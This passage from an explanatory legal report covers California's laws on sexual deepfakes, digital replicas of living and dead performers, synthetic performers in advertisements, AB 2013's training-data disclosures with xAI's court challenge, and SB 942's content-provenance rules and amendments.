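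The question has mattered less since Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. Section 230 does not stop Congress from imposing new duties on platforms. The 48-hour deadline is also much more useful to most victims than California's 30 days.

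### The Grok investigation

In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after people used its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs and the images spread on X. xAI has separately sued the state over AB 2013.

The 2024 laws do not fit this case well. SB 926 is written for one person who both creates and distributes a fake, but in this case a user typed the request, a company's model made the picture, and either might have posted it. The child pornography offences require knowledge, which is easier to prove against the user than against a company whose system answers requests automatically. SB 981 applies only once a victim has reported an image. None of these laws expressly requires developers to stop their models from producing sexual fakes. SB 1047 would probably not have done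 so either, because such images fall well short of its definition of critical harm.

Two points favour the state. Section 230 would be a weaker defence for xAI, because it is harder to argue that an image is someone else's content when xAI's own model generated it. In October 2025, Newsom also signed AB 621, which strengthened victims' right to sue over sexual deepfakes and extended liability to those who knowingly help to distribute them. Liability for helping with distribution is closer to a company's role than anything in the 2024 package.

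### Contracts for digital replicas

AB 2602 protects living performers from signing away rights to their digital replicas without understanding what they have agreed to. According to the law firm Proskauer, the bill grew partly out of the settlement of SAG-AFTRA's 2023 strike, which included terms on AI. When Assemblymember Ash Kalra introduced the bill, his office said that the union's members might already have such protection, but that voice actors and others outside its agreements did not (Office of Assemblymember Kalra, 2024).

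Under the final statute, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, a clause is unenforceable only if it meets "all of the following conditions", so it must both lack specificity and involve a performer who had no representation. The summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a clause as unenforceable "unless" it was specific and the performer had representation, which suggests that failing either test is enough to void it. The details after that summary, however, said that both failures must be present.

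1. It allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A missing description does not count against the clause if the uses are consistent with the contract and with the fundamental character of the original recording.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with clear commercial terms in a signed document, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

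Suppose an actor with no lawyer or union takes three days' work as a waitress in a television drama. Her contract lets the studio use a digital replica of her "for any purpose". A year later the studio generates a replica of her to play a murderer in a horror film. The clause meets all three conditions, so the studio cannot rely on it. The rest of the contract survives, including her pay and the studio's right to the scenes she filmed. The result changes with the facts:

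| Different fact | Can the studio rely on the clause? |
|---|---|
| The clause names the horror film and the role | Yes, because it is reasonably specific |
| A lawyer negotiated the replica rights and she signed clear terms | Yes, even if the description of uses is vague |
| She had a union, but its agreement does not mention replicas | No |
| The studio only uses the replica to correct a line in her waitress scene | Probably, because that is consistent with the contract and the original recording |

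AB 2602 is therefore weaker than it sounds. A performer can still sign away almost everything by relying on a careless lawyer, or by accepting a detailed but terrible deal without representation. The law does cover some old contracts, because it applies to any new replica performance recorded from 2025 onwards, no matter when the parties signed.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, at first opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and the Assembly committee adopted many of its requests. By the time the bill reached the Senate Judiciary Committee, the recording industry's association supported it, and the committee received no timely opposition. The compromise probably also protects the law from a First Amendment challenge, because the law does not ban any film or recording and a studio can avoid it by describing what the studio plans to do.

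### Replicas of dead performers

California already let heirs sue over the use of a dead celebrity's likeness on products or in advertising, but it largely exempted films, songs and other expressive works. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of James Dean, saying film-makers cast a digital replica of him in 2019, 64 years after his death.

AB 1836, which SAG-AFTRA also sponsored, partly removes the exemption. Anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a digital replica of a dead person in an audiovisual work or sound recording needs consent from whoever controls the rights. Without consent, they owe $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024). The law covers people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at their death or because of it. Heirs must register their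 claim with the state before they can recover damages for a use.

The law does not require consent for news and sports coverage, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody or fleeting uses. It also exempts documentaries and biographical dramas, even partly fictional ones, unless they are meant to create the false impression of an authentic recording and do so. A biopic could therefore recreate a dead singer on stage, but a record company could not release a "new" album in her voice without permission. These exceptions cover much of the speech that a court would worry about, and parody does not need a label like the one that Mendez thought would ruin the joke.

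Heirs' rights end 70 years after the performer's death. Dean died in September 1955, so AB 1836 protected his likeness for only nine months. The bill also kept an older sentence that limits liability to uses connected with products, services and their advertising. A studio could argue that this sentence still excludes films, although a court would probably resist a reading that defeated the amendment's purpose.

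### The 2026 laws on likenesses and advertisements

AB 2602 can void a contract clause, but it does not itself punish anyone for using a replica. Newsom signed SB 1111 on 30 September 2026. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), it provides that a "voice" or "likeness" in the state's right of publicity law for living people includes a digital replica, and it applies the criminal laws on false impersonation to certain uses of replicas. The Senate Committee on Public Safety knew of no opposition to the bill. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by the same author, Senator Angelique Ashby, in 2025. Because the right of publicity law concerns products and advertising, SB 1111's change to it may help someone less if a studio puts her replica in a horror film than if it uses the replica to sell soap.

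Ashby's other bill, SB 1050, addresses a case that neither law covers. It requires a clear disclosure when an advertisement prominently features a "synthetic performer", meaning a realistic AI-made performer whom nobody would recognise as a particular real person. Newsom signed it at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters on 16 September 2026. SAG-AFTRA helped to draft the bill, and the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, presented it as a protection for consumers as well as human performers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier version suggested wording such as "no human performer is depicted" and exempted advertisements for films and other expressive works.

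New York had acted first. Its law took effect on 9 June 2026, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). California's version also covers voiceovers and relies on the state's existing false advertising law for enforcement.

The advertising industry argued that SB 1050 "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", as MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reported. Commercial speech is speech tied to selling a product, and governments may regulate it more freely than political speech. Courts have often upheld rules that make sellers disclose plain facts about what they sell. The industry could reasonably object that SB 1050 concerns the actor in the advertisement, not the product, and that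 a synthetic actor need not mislead anyone about the product. California still has a much easier case here than it had when it tried to require labels on Kohls's parodies.

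## The laws on training data and on identifying AI-made content

AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained their AI on, and SB 942 requires them to mark the images, video and audio that their systems produce. Neither law bans any content. Both concern facts about a product, so California can defend them as rules on commercial speech, an argument it did not have for the election laws that Judge Mendez struck down. AB 2013 is still being challenged in court, and the case could affect disclosure laws well beyond California. Legislators have amended SB 942 twice.

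### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any person, company or government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for Californians to use (Goodwin, 2025). A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, which can include fine-tuning. A small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model to this extent and puts the result online therefore has to publish its own summary.

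California Civil Code section 3111 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their website before they release a system or a substantial update, even if the system is free. The summary must cover at least twelve topics. The law exempts systems that serve only security and integrity purposes, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence or national security systems that only federal bodies can use. It has no exemption for trade secrets.

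AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that an Assembly committee expected enforcement through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that California's Justice Department had asked for money to monitor compliance. As of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance on how detailed a developer's summary of its training data must be, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

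### What OpenAI and xAI published

The table compares OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* and the disclosure at the end of xAI's (2025) safety framework with the twelve topics. Developers divide training data into tokens, which are small pieces such as parts of words.

| Topic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers | Public internet data, third parties, users (except for Grok 1), contractors and xAI itself |
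| How the data serves the system's purpose | Helps systems understand language and the world | Helps make models "maximally truth-seeking" |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Repeats the list of sources and adds training techniques |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain | Some data is in the public domain, and xAI has the rights it needs to the rest |
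| Bought or licensed | Mentions partnerships but not their terms | Some datasets bought or licensed |
| Personal information | Some data may include it | Datasets may incidentally include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it | Datasets may incidentally include it |
| Cleaning and processing | Various techniques, to improve performance and accuracy | Done to prepare data for several stages of training |
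| Collection period | Since about 2018, and continuing | Since March 2023, and continuing |
| First use | 2021 | The month when each of eight models began training |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used, especially in the later stages of training |

Neither company names a single website, publisher or dataset. OpenAI says what kinds of content it used, while xAI is clearer about when it trained each model. xAI also avoids the copyright question, because having "the necessary rights" to data could mean having a licence, believing that training is fair use, or both. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings finds out only that xAI has collected public internet data since 2023.

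Developers disclose somewhat more in the European Union. xAI (2026) filled in a standard form for Grok 4.5 alone, giving a size bracket for its text data and mentioning scientific text, legal and official documents, social media posts and source code. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise covers one model and its later releases. California gave developers a list of topics but no form, so they can cover all their models in a few paragraphs.

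### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its own disclosure carries the date of the following day. The suit makes three claims: that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes property without compensation in violation of the Fifth, and is too vague to follow.

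The property claim depends on what the law forces xAI to reveal. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. xAI's boldest argument is that a disclosure law seizes trade secrets outright, but Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knew of nobody who had won with it. The more common argument is that a regulation goes far enough to amount to a taking. Courts then weigh the economic damage, the rule's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep its secret.

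xAI's best point here is that AB 2013 also covers systems released as far back as 2022. A company can avoid a new disclosure rule by staying out of the market, but it cannot undo a release it has already made. Even so, a high-level summary need not give much away. As Hattingh explains, a company can say that it filters its data without describing the filter. xAI argued in its reply brief that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. That might be true of a list of named datasets, but it is hard to believe of the disclosure xAI has published, and the company has since told Europeans more.

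According to PPC Land, the complaint alleged that the law was vague about whether a developer could give "the Internet" as a source or had to list items such as the Library of Congress. The question is fair, and the statute does not settle it.

### Why the judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Bernal responded to the claim that the law is vague by saying that a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He did not decide whether "training" data and "development" data mean the same thing in the law.

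The First Amendment claim was closer. xAI argued for strict scrutiny, saying California was trying to influence its models' output by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill. He thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for example, someone might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data.

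Courts have two main tests for laws that compel commercial speech. The test from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, is easier for the state to meet. It allows a government to require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. The test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which concerned an electricity company's advertising, is harder to meet. The state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

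Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 would pass the *Zauderer* test. But the Supreme Court has seldom used that test except to correct misleading advertisements, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. He found it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but evidence might later show that they did little to help with important decisions, or that a narrower law could achieve California's aim. The Ninth Circuit has also held that satisfying consumers' curiosity is generally not a substantial enough interest by itself. Bernal therefore saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

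xAI has a reasonable objection to this reasoning. *Central Hudson* puts the burden of justifying the law on the state, so gaps in the evidence should count against California, even at an early stage. Bernal treated them largely as a reason why xAI had not yet proved its case.

The vague summaries that developers have published also create a problem for California. If the state accepts disclosures like OpenAI's, AB 2013 places almost no burden on developers, but the state will find it harder to argue that the law directly advances consumers' interests. Demanding the names of datasets would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim. California would probably do best to ask for the kind of detail that developers already publish in Europe.

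### The appeal

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta answered that AB 2013 covers "classic commercial speech", as reported in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against governments, filed a brief that opposes xAI. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that help accurate information about products reach the public.

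The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reported. It is a good question, because almost any fact about a product could help some consumer. The court had not ruled by 28 November and appears not to have ruled by early December. Bernal has paused the case in his own court, and developers must meanwhile keep complying with AB 2013.

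For other laws, the choice of test matters more than what happens to AB 2013. The table summarises the likely effects described in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

| Test | Who supports it in this case | Likely effect on other AI disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | xAI | Nearly all would be at risk |
| *Central Hudson* | Bernal, in the decision under appeal | Companies would have stronger grounds to sue and could delay some laws |
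| *Zauderer*, or a similarly lenient test | California and its supporters | Most would probably survive |

The laws at risk include SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act, which also requires disclosures about catastrophic risk. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage to other laws. SB 53, for instance, lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief against xAI, expected the courts to lean towards California. The judges could also decide only that Bernal was entitled to wait for more evidence, which would leave most of the dispute unsettled.

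### What the climate ruling suggests

Nine days before the argument, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two other California disclosure laws, this time about climate change. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks every two years. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the court divided them:

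| Required disclosure | Result on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations | Stays in force |
| Emissions from the energy it buys | Stays in force |
| Indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers | Blocked, as probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks | Blocked, as probably unconstitutional |

The result is moderately good for AB 2013. Most of its twelve topics cover facts about developers' own data, such as its size, its age and whether they paid for it. Disclosing these facts is more like reporting a company's own emissions than forecasting financial risk. The comparison is imperfect because companies have established ways to measure emissions, while nobody has defined the "high-level summary" that AB 2013 requires. Developers must also give some explanation of how their datasets serve the system's purpose, which xAI can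 argue is opinion.

There is more reason for concern about SB 53, because a safety framework describes how a developer assesses and plans for catastrophic risks. That involves prediction and judgement, much as a climate-risk report does. California could answer that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors or shoppers. This would help under *Central Hudson*, where the strength of the state's interest counts, but it would not make a prediction the kind of plain fact that *Zauderer* covers.

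### SB 942 as Newsom signed it

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, is meant to help people tell whether a picture, video or audio recording came from AI. It does not cover text. As signed in 2024, it applied to companies whose generative AI systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users and were publicly accessible in California. These companies had to offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and embed a latent disclosure in the content. A latent disclosure is machine-readable information that records the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

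Suppose a man in Fresno uses a popular image generator to make a realistic picture of a burning apartment block, and posts it during a wildfire. Under the original rules, the company had to offer him a visible label, which he could decline, and include the latent disclosure in the file regardless. A neighbour could upload the picture to the company's detection tool, or paste in a link, and learn that the company's system had made it.

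This works only if the neighbour knows which company's tool to use, since each tool only has to detect its own company's content. A negative result from one tool does not show that the fire is real. If the man had used a generator with half a million users, the law would not have required anyone to mark the picture.

Under SB 942, companies that licensed their systems to others also had to require customers, in the licence, to keep the latent disclosure working. A company that learned that a customer had disabled it had 96 hours to revoke the licence. Each violation carried a $5,000 penalty, and each day counted as a new violation. State and local government lawyers could sue.

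### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but AB 853, which Newsom signed in October 2025, delayed it to 2 August 2026. AB 853 also extended the law beyond the companies that make AI systems. From 2027, large online platforms would have to check for standard provenance data (information about where a file came from and how it has changed), show users what they found, and avoid knowingly removing it. Sites that host AI systems for download would be barred from knowingly offering systems that lacked the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices would have to let users of new devices include a latent disclosure in their recordings, so that people could identify authentic pictures as well as artificial ones.

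SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026, less than two months after SB 942's duties began, and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes:

| | SB 942 as signed | After SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies with systems that have more than one million monthly users | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California |
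| Free tool | AI detection tool | Disclosure verification tool, which a third party may supply |
| Visible label | Companies must offer it | No longer required |
| Latent disclosure | Identifies the company, system, time and file | Must also say whether the system created or altered the content, and follow widely recognised standards |
| Customer disables the disclosure | Company revokes the licence within 96 hours | Company has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the customer, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it |

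If the customer fails to act or to report back, the company must tell the attorney general. Companies do not have to monitor their customers for violations. SB 1000 exempts assistive technology until 2029 and sets a $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming the exemption.

The tool's new name is more accurate, because a tool that reads embedded information can confirm that a company marked a picture but can't detect AI in a picture without a mark. Common standards should also make it easier for one tool to read several companies' marks. Losing the visible label matters less than it might seem, because someone who wants to deceive people would never have chosen to add it.

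Removing the user threshold extends the law to small image generators, but it may burden the people least able to do the work. A student who puts a homemade image generator online now has the same basic duties as Google. Letting providers use a third party's verification tool should reduce the burden, if someone offers a suitable one cheaply.

A broad win for xAI could also threaten SB 942, since requiring a company to embed its name in every file compels speech too. SB 942 would be easier for California to defend than AB 2013, because the system's name and the time of creation are plain facts that reveal nothing about how the company built its model.

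### Whether the marks survive

How well a latent disclosure survives depends on where the company puts it. Metadata, information stored in the same file as the picture, can hold everything the law requires, but it is lost in a screenshot, and platforms often remove it from uploads. A watermark changes the picture itself in ways that people do not notice. It can survive a screenshot and moderate compression, but heavy editing or redrawing by another AI model can destroy it.

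SB 1000 requires disclosures to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. That qualification matters because no known method resists every determined attempt at removal. AB 853's rule for platforms should help when ordinary reposting accidentally strips the metadata. It will not help if someone posts a screenshot of a picture that carried only metadata, because the platform will have nothing to detect. The disclosures are therefore more useful for tracing careless or innocent sharing than for catching careful deceivers, who can also use a model from a developer that ignores California law.

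### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

No federal measure appears to have overridden AB 2013 or SB 942 as of early December 2026. Congress came closest with a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. Goodwin warned that the moratorium would override California's AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That description closely matches xAI's complaint about AB 2013. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration would still need a court ruling or an act of Congress.
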